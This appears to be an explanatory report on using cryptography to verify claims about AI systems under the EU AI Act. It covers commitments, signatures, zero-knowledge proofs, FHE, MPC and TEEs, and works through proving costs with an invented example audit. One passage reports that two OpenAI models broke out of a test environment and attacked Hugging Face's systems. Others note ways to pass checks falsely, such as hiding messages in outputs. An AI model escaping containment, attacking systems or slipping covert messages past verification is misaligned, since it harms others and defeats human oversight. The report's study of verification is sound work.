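# Obstacles to using cryptography in AI governance: computing cost, key management and missing standards

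## What regulators want checked and which cryptographic tools can check it

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret and of showing that nobody has forged or altered it. A regulator may need to check a claim about an AI system, such as which model a company runs or how much computation went into training it, while the company has good reasons not to hand over the model's weights, its training data or its users' messages. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Several cryptographic tools let one party check a statement about data that another party keeps secret, and researchers have proposed using them to check such claims about AI systems.

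Cryptographic checks face three obstacles. First, they add overhead, meaning extra time, memory or money, which engineers express as a multiple or percentage of what the computation needs without the checks. Second, they depend on secret keys, which someone has to create, store, share and replace across organisations that do not trust each other. Third, few shared standards define what counts as valid evidence, so a regulator who receives a proof may have no agreed basis for accepting it.

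### Why the rules rest on self-reports

Most current rules for advanced AI rely on developers to report on themselves. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example because so much of it depends on one number. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. That puts the model in the "systemic risk" category, and its developer must also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents.

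Developers count their own training compute. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's text, the provider (the Act's term for the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that demonstrates this. Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold, because training takes long planning and an upfront allocation of computing power. This is a good reason to ask the provider first, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe the answer.

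The count also leaves room for judgement. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows any method of estimation, provided that the result is accurate to within 30% in the provider's own "best judgement" and that the provider documents its assumptions. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps ten, the computation behind all 100 counts, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. Failed experiments do not count, nor does training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. An outsider could not repeat the calculation without the developer's records.

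Other governments are in much the same position. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found the same weakness in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither provides for independent verification. Kwon and Casper add that in the EU, the provider also decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

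The Commission can check a company's claims itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it evaluate models with access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement has begun with questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes information requests as the foundation of enforcement, with direct evaluation reserved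 for cases where the answers fall short.

Limited staff and companies' control over disclosure restrict how far direct inspection can replace self-reports. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Much information still reaches the regulator only when a company chooses to publish it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* in the Chinese outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026).

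The other limit is confidentiality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but also that many of the details an outsider would need are legitimately secret. They note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Every additional copy of a model's weights, including one held by a regulator, gives thieves another chance to steal them. Brundage and colleagues propose that professional auditors see secret material under strict terms. Cryptography could reduce how much secret material anyone has to see.

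### The example audit

An invented case, the example audit, supplies the worked numbers from here on. One developer serves one model with 31 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The model gives 100 million answers a day, averaging 500 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), which makes 50 billion tokens of output daily. The regulator wants to check three claims:

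- (a) the model that users reach is the one that the evaluators tested;
- (b) training followed the procedure, and used the amount of computation, that the developer declared;
- (c) an outside tester can put secret questions to the secret weights and get genuine answers.

Claim (a) could fail through fraud or through ordinary maintenance. A developer might swap in a cheaper model after the evaluation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists lying about the identity of the deployed model among the threats that arise once a model is in service, and points out that the compute thresholds in existing rules impose no obligations at that stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a less deliberate route, which they call configuration drift. The weights stay the same, but an accurate audit stops describing the system people use because the company changes the hidden instructions that precede each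 conversation, relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or routes some users to a different model.

For claim (b), the Commission's formulas show how much can hang on figures that only the developer holds. For large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 31-billion-parameter model therefore reaches 10^25 operations at about 54 trillion tokens. If the developer reported 45 trillion, the estimate would be 8.4 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, but the permitted 30% error stretches to 1.09 × 10^25, which is over it. The Commission's other method works from hardware:

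C = N × L × H × U,

that is, the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they achieved on average. Take 4.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, at the peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second that the Commission uses in its own worked example. At 50% utilisation the total is again 8.4 × 10^24. At 60% it is just over 10^25. Ten percentage points in the developer's internal logs would decide whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

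Claim (c) involves secrets on both sides. A developer who sees the test questions can train the model to pass the test, and a tester who receives the weights could leak them. To protect the tester's secrets, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but it has to trust the provider to comply.

### The tools

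Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the integrity problem as assuring a program's user that Output = Program(Input) and that nobody has tampered with any of the three. Confidentiality is a separate property, and the tools differ considerably in how much of each they provide.

The simplest tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. The weights in the example audit fill 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces them to 32 bytes. A developer who publishes that string has made a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a large piece of data without revealing it. If even one weight changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. When the data is short enough to guess, such as a yes-or-no answer,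 the committing party mixes in a random number before hashing, since otherwise anyone could hash both possibilities and compare. A commitment proves only that a file is the same one the developer committed to. The regulator still has to trust whoever confirmed that the fingerprint belongs to the weights the evaluators tested, and still has no evidence about which weights the servers have loaded.

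Most of the remaining tools need keys. The US standards agency NIST, in its *key* entry, defines a key as a parameter that determines how a cryptographic algorithm operates. In practice, it is a long number. The algorithm is usually public, so all the protection comes from the key. According to IEEE's *Key* page, someone with the right key can encrypt, decrypt or sign, while these operations are computationally infeasible for anyone without it.

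A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. The signer hashes a document and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then test the signature against the document and the public key, and the test fails if a single character has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this document, but it does not keep the document secret. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a named organisation. The authority's key may need a certificate too, and the chain ends at a root of trust, the key or component on which all later signatures in the system depend.

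A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the document. Suppose the laboratory that evaluated a model signs its report, and an employee of the developer copies the laboratory's private key. The developer can now sign a favourable report on a model that the laboratory never saw, and the regulator's software will accept it. A signature is therefore reliable only if its key has stayed secret. Even then, the signed statement may be false. A developer can use its own key to sign a false compute figure, though the signature will make the figure hard to disown later.

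A zero-knowledge proof goes further because it covers the computation itself. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a stated computation was correct without revealing anything else about the prover's private inputs. For claim (a), the developer would first publish a commitment to the evaluated weights. It could then attach to each answer a proof of the statement "I know weights that match this commitment, and running the model with them on this question gives this answer." The verifier needs only the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, and in the forms most common today, checking the proof takes far less work than rerunning the model. Allen and colleagues note that the verifier relies on the hardness of certain mathematical problems and not on any person or company. Some proof systems, however, add a one-time setup, and the verifier must trust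 that whoever ran it destroyed the secret values involved. The prover must also hold all the private inputs in readable form. That suits claims (a) and (b), where every secret belongs to the developer, but not a test in which the tester also has secrets.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone compute on data without decrypting it. The tester encrypts the secret questions with its own key and sends them to the developer. The developer runs the model on them and returns encrypted answers that only the tester can decrypt. The weights never leave the developer. But FHE alone doesn't prove which weights the developer used. The developer could run a safer model without the tester noticing, so the tester must either trust the developer or demand a separate proof.

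Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Many versions split each number into random shares. To split 12 between two parties, a program might give one 875 and the other −863, which add up to 12. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so neither share alone reveals anything about the original number. The parties can add secret numbers by each adding its own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. The tester and the developer could run the whole model this way. Each must trust that no more than a set number of participants collude and that the others enter their real data. MPC alone also produces nothing that a regulator or other outside party can check, but Allen and colleagues describe one line of research in which the participants also jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof.

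The last tool, a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and operator, so that even the operating system cannot read or alter it. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. Typically, the chip hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and a remote verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. In principle, TEEs could be used to check all three claims. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a sandbox for regulators in which the model runs inside TEEs. The model's weights stay hidden from the regulators, and a signed record of each action lets several regulators check the same run.

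This approach requires the verifier to trust more parties, including the chip's manufacturer, and to assume that nothing leaks through side effects such as timing. Allen and colleagues stress that the designs now common in data centres do not aim to resist physical attack, so the verifier must also trust anyone who can physically touch the machine. This is awkward in an audit because the developer under inspection, or a cloud company it pays, normally has the machine in its own building.

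In practice these tools work in combination, and a commitment to the weights sits underneath most of the arrangements that researchers propose.

| Tool | What it proves | What it hides | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Possible use in the example audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and commitment | Data used or shown later matches data fixed earlier | The committed data | The hash function; whoever linked the fingerprint to the evaluated weights | Fixing the identity of the evaluated weights and of the training data |
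| Digital signature and certificate | Someone with a particular private key approved exactly this document | Nothing | The key's holder to keep it secret; the authority that issued the certificate | Tying the evaluators to their report and the developer to its declarations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation was correct | The prover's private inputs, such as weights | The underlying mathematics; in some systems, whoever ran the setup | Served model matches evaluated model; training matches declaration |
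| FHE | Nothing by itself | The tester's questions and answers, from the developer | The developer to run the agreed model | Secret questions on secret weights |
| MPC | Nothing to outsiders, unless the parties add a proof | Each party's input, from the other parties | Enough participants not to collude; each to supply its real input | Secret questions on secret weights |
| TEE with attestation | Particular code is running on a genuine chip | Data inside the TEE, from the machine's owner and operator | The chip's manufacturer; whoever has physical access to the machine | All three claims |

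## Turning a legal rule into a statement that can be proved

A zero-knowledge proof can only cover a statement precise enough for a program with all the data to check. Legal rules are seldom that precise. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes the duties in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act as specifications that nobody has written in a specification language, and finds that audit practice varies as a result. For example, Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require documentation that high-risk systems manage risk and perform accurately and robustly, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) examines whether an engineering team could implement each requirement in Articles 8 to 15 as written for a system built on a language model, and records seven gaps.

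Someone has to translate the legal rule into a statement that can be proved, and a proof cannot show that the translation is faithful. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) calls this the "specification gap". A certificate shows that a computation met the condition someone encoded, but the people who govern the system have to judge whether that condition captures what the law requires.

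### Writing the statement

Whoever translates a legal rule into a provable statement has to decide what object the statement is about, what computation was run on that object, which inputs are public and which are private, and who will verify the result. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a system that proves answers from language models with public weights. Its statement is a useful template with five parts: a commitment to the weights, a decoding policy, the user's prompt, the model's answer, and a nonce (a random number the user picks for that request).

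The object of the statement is the set of weights behind the commitment, so it matters who publishes the commitment. Solberg has a registry publish it, along with a fingerprint of every other constant in the computation. The company running the model must never supply either, because a company that picks the constants can change the function. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint. In the example audit the weights are secret, so the evaluators would have to compute the commitment from the files they tested and sign it.

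The statement has to specify the computation in more detail than "run the model". A language model gives a score to every possible next token, and the decoding policy determines how the program picks one, how much randomness it uses and when it stops. Solberg includes the stopping rule because otherwise the beginning of any valid answer would also count as valid, and a company could cut answers short. Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next token for a given text. A company that controls the randomness can also rerun a question until it likes the answer, so Solberg's system derives the randomness by hashing the user's nonce together with the commitment, the prompt and the policy. The company can still refuse requests until it receives a nonce that produces an answer it likes, so Solberg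 suggests that users count refusals.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of a model's score on test data, makes the architecture, the test sequences, the commitment and the claimed score public, and keeps the weights and all intermediate values private. A chat product adds hidden instructions to these inputs. Solberg's verifier must see the full text that the model read. It rejects a proof about a text with a hidden beginning, because that proves a different statement. A developer that wants to keep its instructions secret would have to commit to them and make them a private input. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is working towards proofs that hide both the instructions and the model's hidden reasoning.

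A proof can reveal an input even if the input is labelled private. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one reveals a few values computed from the weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct every weight. The developer in the example audit gives that many answers in about 16 seconds.

The choice of verifier limits the other design choices. Sable's proofs run to hundreds of megabytes, which an auditor can handle but most users would not want to. The verifier also needs the question and answer in readable form, so a regulator that checks proofs of ordinary users' conversations will see those conversations. The regulator can avoid this by sending its own questions through the service the public uses, provided the developer cannot tell that they come from the regulator.

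### The statement for claim (a)

The basic proof for claim (a) covered only the weights, a question and an answer. Adding the hidden instructions, the decoding policy and the randomness changes the statement to: "I know weights W and hidden instructions h that match the published commitments, and running the agreed function with W on h followed by question x, using the published decoding policy and randomness r, gives exactly answer y." W and h are private, and everything else is public.

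| Legal wording | Provable statement | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| "the model" | The weights and hidden instructions match their commitments, and the program followed the published decoding policy | Filters, connected tools and any other software around the model |
| "that users reach" | The agreed function gives exactly the answer that this user received | Every answer for which nobody asks for a proof |
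| "is the one that the evaluators tested" | The commitments are those that the evaluators computed and signed | Whether the evaluators computed them from the right files, and whether their tests were any good |

The third column is longer than a regulator would like, but some of its entries can be moved into the statement. For example, the developer could also commit to a filter and prove that it ran. Each addition makes the computation larger and adds a component that the developer cannot change without a new commitment.

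### From proved scores to proved answers

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of linking an evaluation to later use. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The provider commits to its weights with a hash and runs the model over a test set. For each test item, it proves that weights with this hash turn the input into the recorded output. Anyone can then work out the score. If a user later doubts an answer, the provider must prove that weights with the same hash produce it.

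South and colleagues tried eight tiny models, from a regression with about 30 parameters to an image generator with just over a million. Their language model had 250,000 parameters, about 124,000 times fewer than the model in the example audit, and a proof for it took 46 minutes.

They also found that a provider publishing a score must choose how much to reveal. If it releases every proved output, outsiders can look for problems hidden by the overall score, such as a face recognition system that does well overall but badly on darker faces. However, a competitor can also use those outputs to train a copy of the model. The provider can instead add a proof that the scoring was done correctly and publish only the total, but outsiders then can't look for hidden problems.

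Proving is much slower than answering, so South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove the answer later, only if challenged. In the example audit, suppose the developer secretly used another model for 1% of answers and the regulator challenged 1,000 answers at random. The chance of missing every substitution would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the developer substituted only one answer in a thousand, the chance would rise to 37%. A late proof shows that the provider has weights that can produce the answer but, as South and colleagues concede, not that the provider used them at the time. This matters little for an exact match on a 500-token answer, because a different model would rarely have written the same 500 tokens.

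A more serious weakness is that a developer could still train its model to pass the published tests, which would make the score misleading even though all the proofs were valid.

Later systems have mostly extended what a proof can cover. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys systems including zkLLM, which proves one pass through models of up to 13 billion parameters, and DeepProve, which proves a whole generated answer, though for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* lets an auditor choose the test sequences and handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. Solberg reports proofs for models of about 32 billion parameters, and describes FlashProve as proving answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) instead builds proofs into a company's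 usual process for developing and running a model, and tests this on a financial-risk audit.

### How a valid proof can miss the rule

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A 32-bit float has 24 binary digits of precision, so near 10^8 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. The order of operations therefore changes the result:

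(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

A graphics chip adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and the order can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in models that turn text into lists of numbers, changing the number of texts processed together changed the results by up to about 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 16-bit. Differences that small are usually harmless, but they can change which token the program picks when two candidates have almost equal scores. Every later token then follows from a different text.

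Proof systems work with whole numbers, so researchers usually prove the computation of an integer version of the model. In Solberg's version, the weights become whole numbers from −127 to 127, and lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential. On passages from Wikipedia, the integer version of one 32-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 81.8% and the original scored 83.2%. FlashProve's integer model matched its original more often, at 93.2% of positions in one set of texts and 90.6% in another.

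A loss of 1.4 points on an exam may be acceptable, but the statement for claim (a) requires exactly the same answer. Even if the two versions agreed at 99% of positions and disagreements were independent, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would match in full. An honest developer that served the floating-point model and kept the integer version for proofs would fail almost every challenge. Solberg concludes that the developer has to serve the integer model. The evaluators must then test the integer model too, since a report on the floating-point model would describe a model that users never reach.

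The regulator could instead accept approximate matches, as South and colleagues do, since rounding changed some of their outputs by a few percent. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that this tolerance allows cheating, for instance by hiding messages in the output or running unreported software. Cankaya shows that common inference programs give repeatable floating-point results if the auditor knows enough about how the program was run, and reproduces them bit for bit by imitating several Nvidia chips in software. But an auditor who recomputes the answer needs the secret weights. Song is trying to prove ordinary floating-point serving directly, without revealing the weights, though part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open.

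Faulty code can also let a proof pass verification when it was made with a different model from the one it supposedly describes. Xia and colleagues modified a public version of zkLLM to make it faster, and found that it still rejected shortened inputs and corrupted intermediate values. But when they changed only the values of the weights, the proof still verified, because this version of the code did not tie those values to the claim. In the example audit, a prover running this code could certify any substitute model with the same shape as the evaluated one. A regulator can test for this fault by having someone alter a weight and checking that verification fails.

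The arithmetic needs similar care because proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so values wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 equals 9, and a prover could pass off 9 as the sum unless the system also proves that the true total is below 101. Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and applies such limits to every step.

Nor does a correct proof of inference establish that a large model did the work, as Xia and colleagues point out.

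### Rules that depend on judgement

Some rules depend on a word that no program can evaluate. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, Article 9 calls for a process that identifies "acceptable" levels of remaining risk. If an expert decides what is acceptable, the statement to be proved has to refer to the expert's decision.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies whether such statements can have zero-knowledge proofs. It models the judge as an oracle, a function that can be queried but not inspected. The claim to prove is that there is some secret data that a given program would accept after querying the oracle as it runs. In one example, an employer wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer should not see. In another, a company wants to show that a secret molecule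 passes laboratory tests.

A proof from October 2026 shows that no zero-knowledge method works for all computations of this kind, even if the verifier may spend much longer than the computation takes. The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones that people can read only by asking the oracle. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as a molecule, and each column for a test, with zero meaning a pass. The prover claims to know a row that is all zeros. With 20 columns and 2^20 rows (about a million), each row has about a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros, so the table has one such row on average and none about 37% of the time.

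Now suppose that no row of the table is all zeros. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it contains only zeros and otherwise follows the honest procedure. Its messages are exactly those an honest prover would send if the row really were all zeros, so the verifier can detect the lie only by querying the oracle about that row. To do that, it has to know which row the prover picked, and the row is the secret. Any verifier that reliably catches cheats will therefore also learn the secret from honest provers. This rules out even a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge, namely that the verifier cannot recover the secret in full.

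Adding a second prover does not help. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI, two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the single verifier, so the same proof applies.

The result rules out only a general method. Its hard case assumes that the oracle's answers are random and unrelated, which a competent physician's are not, so a particular legal test may still have enough structure to allow a private proof. The result does not affect claim (a), because checking an answer against committed weights is an ordinary computation that does not require a judge.

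Chiesa and colleagues also show that having the judge sign each answer together with the question avoids this difficulty. The verifier had to question the judge only because it could not otherwise tell a genuine answer from an invented one. With signatures, the prover can keep the secret data, questions and answers private, and prove in zero knowledge that the program accepts and that every signature is valid under the judge's public key. This works for every computation of this kind, assuming only that secure hash functions exist. But the verifier has to trust the judge to sign only genuine answers and to guard the signing key, and the judge sees every question.

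Claim (c) could use this arrangement. A tester asks the model 1,000 secret questions, and an expert reads each exchange and signs a verdict on whether the answer was dangerous. The tester can then prove to the regulator that the expert found at most ten dangerous answers, without revealing any of the questions. The tester should commit to the full list of questions beforehand, and the statement should require a verdict on every one of them. Otherwise the tester could ask 2,000 questions and prove the claim about the 1,000 with the most favorable verdicts.

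## What it costs to prove which model gave an answer

Claim (a) in the example audit requires the developer to prove that the committed weights produced a given answer. With FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much time on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) as generating it. Older systems took thousands of times as long. Most busy services couldn't prove every answer, but they could prove a random sample, which is enough to catch any widespread substitution of other weights.

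### Turning a network into equations

The developer first rewrites the model's computation as equations over a finite field, which here means whole numbers modulo a prime. For example, an artificial neuron with secret weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 4 computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and passes the result through a non-linear function. The developer writes one equation for each product, one for the sum, and a condition for the non-linear function. The witness is the set of private numbers that satisfy all of these, including intermediate results such as 6, 20 and 26. The developer has to prove that it knows a valid witness without revealing it.

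Xia and colleagues estimate that one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes roughly 10^13 multiplications and additions. A verifier who checked them one at a time would do as much work as the developer and would see every weight. Current systems avoid both problems by combining commitments that the prover can open in part, the sumcheck protocol for matrix products, and lookup tables for non-linear steps.

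To check an ordinary SHA-256 fingerprint, the verifier needs the whole file. With a Merkle tree, the prover can reveal one piece and show that it belongs to the committed data. The prover cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the commitment, remains. To open one piece out of a million, the prover reveals that piece and 20 hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the commitment. Before building the tree, the prover expands the data with an error-correcting code. Any change to the original data then alters a large share of the pieces, so a few random openings will probably reveal it.

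Other systems build commitments from elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues tested both elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments on the same block of a language model. The hash-based version's proof was about seven times larger, but took a third less time to produce and about 60% less time to check. The two versions used different finite fields, so the type of commitment may not explain the whole difference.

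### The sumcheck protocol

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in a product of two matrices is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum without adding it up. A small example, with all arithmetic modulo 97, uses the function

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy.

The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but the same steps work for billions.

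1. The prover adds up over y only, leaves x as a variable X, and sends the result, 5X + 3. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 4, and computes 5 × 4 + 3 = 23. The prover must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends g(4, Y) = 8 + 7Y. The verifier checks that 8 and 15 add up to 23, picks a second challenge, say 5, and computes 8 + 7 × 5 = 43.
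4. The verifier works out g(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 directly. The numbers match, so it accepts.

If the prover had claimed a total of 12, the honest message 5X + 3 would fail the first check, so the prover would have to send something else, such as 6X + 3. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover must then defend another false number (27 instead of 23 if the challenge is 4) and lie again in the next round. The prover gets away with a false total only by being lucky in one of the two rounds, which happens at most 2 times in 97. Real systems draw their challenges from a far larger range.

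The variables stand for the binary digits of a term's position in the sum, so each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The prover's work still grows with the number of terms, because the prover has to go through all the remaining terms in each round, which halve in number each time.

In a real proof, the verifier cannot do the last step alone because the function depends on the secret weights. Instead, the prover opens its commitments at the randomly chosen point and proves that the value is consistent with them, which ties the proof to the evaluated weights. The prover also masks its messages with random numbers because a message like 5X + 3 would otherwise reveal something about the data.

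The verifier does not have to be online, because the prover can derive each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. This keeps the prover from choosing a convenient challenge. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs of this kind from reusable parts, one for each type of operation in a language model, so engineers can assemble a proof for a new model without designing it from scratch.

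This method suits matrix multiplication but not non-linear steps. The exponential function, which models use to turn scores into probabilities, would take many equations to express. The prover and verifier instead agree in advance on a table that lists every allowed input with its output. For 8-bit inputs, the table has 256 rows. A lookup argument then proves that every input-output pair the model used appears in the table, without revealing which rows it used. The computation needed grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

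### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why a proof takes so much longer than the computation it covers. The first is that proofs need arithmetic that AI chips do slowly. These chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. Proof systems use numbers of 31 to 64 bits or, with elliptic curves, about 256 bits, so a chip must do many small multiplications for each large one. Until very recently, provers also didn't use a GPU's tensor cores, the circuits built for AI's matrix multiplications.

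The witness is also much larger than the model because it records every intermediate value and every table lookup. When Xia and colleagues used DeepProve to prove a 1,024-token text on a model with 270 million parameters, the program used 260 gigabytes of the server's main memory, while the model's weights fill about half a gigabyte.

The prover then has to commit to nearly all of this data. In a test that Xia and colleagues cite, a high-end server processor took 463 seconds to commit to a single list of 2^28 numbers (about 1.1 gigabytes) and prove one statement about it. If a large witness doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the prover also has to move it to main memory and load it again to open the commitments.

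### What Xia and colleagues measured

Engineers had mostly sped up individual operations and tested them on generic problems, so it was unclear how much faster a whole proof for a language model would become. Xia and colleagues therefore timed six publicly available provers, divided the running time into eight categories, and compared it where possible with the time the same computation took without a proof on the same machine. They used Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, and server processors. They planned to report the median of three timed runs, but some long jobs had only one or two.

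One experiment used zkLLM to prove one of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This took 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens, a reported 341 times the normal running time, and 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, a reported 249 times. The ratio fell because doubling the text raised proving time by only 42%. Part of the work, such as opening the commitments to the fixed weights, depends on the size of the model and very little on the length of the text.

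These ratios may be far too low. They imply that the normal run took about 0.1 seconds for 1,024 tokens, which is about right for all 32 layers of this model on an A100, but a single layer should take only a few milliseconds. If the ratios compared proving one layer with running the whole model, then proving the whole model would be roughly 8,000 to 11,000 times slower than running it. That would agree better with *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026), which describes zkLLM as thousands of times slower than normal running.

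No single operation took most of the time in all six provers. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens (36%), but at 2,048 tokens computing the witness took 44%. In another prover, sumchecks took 80 to 85%. Speeding up one operation therefore often does little to speed up the whole proof. Even if opening commitments took no time, zkLLM's 1,024-token proof would be only about 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues report that a GPU program called Chimera made sumcheck almost eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

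Memory mainly determined whether a proof could run at all. Moving data took at most 8% of proving time in the cases where it could be measured. But DeepProve stopped with an error on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and finished on one with 80 gigabytes, and it could not handle the 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration tested.

Xia and colleagues also made four changes to zkLLM's software, which together cut proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate results off the disk saved 1.3. A method meant to be faster for the elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds, and computing the witness in integers added 2.2, though the integer change had saved 4.8 seconds on a different server. They caution that this experiment does not establish a limit on what better software could achieve. Provers redesigned from scratch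 have since become much faster.

### Faster provers

In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported taking 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.6 tokens a second. The example audit's 50 billion tokens a day come to about 579,000 a second. Proving them all at zkLLM's rate would take about 227,000 GPUs, and the audit's model is more than twice as large. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time to under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

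Those systems proved a single pass through a model, but a model makes a new pass for each token it writes. Proving 500 passes separately would repeat most of the work 500 times. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, avoided this by proving the whole answer at once, after it was written. The prover runs the model once over the question and answer together, which gives the scores for the next token at every position, and shows that each token in the answer follows from those scores. They reported proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over many machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the Gemma tests on their own server and reached 89% of the published speed.

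In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model the size of the one in the example audit. It used one H100, a newer and faster GPU than the A100. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze, compares the start-up's launch announcement with its technical post. In the announcement, Attestable said it had solved a problem that others considered impossible. In the technical post, it called the measurements "alpha results", limited texts to 16,000 tokens, and said the system converts matrix products to 8-bit integers.

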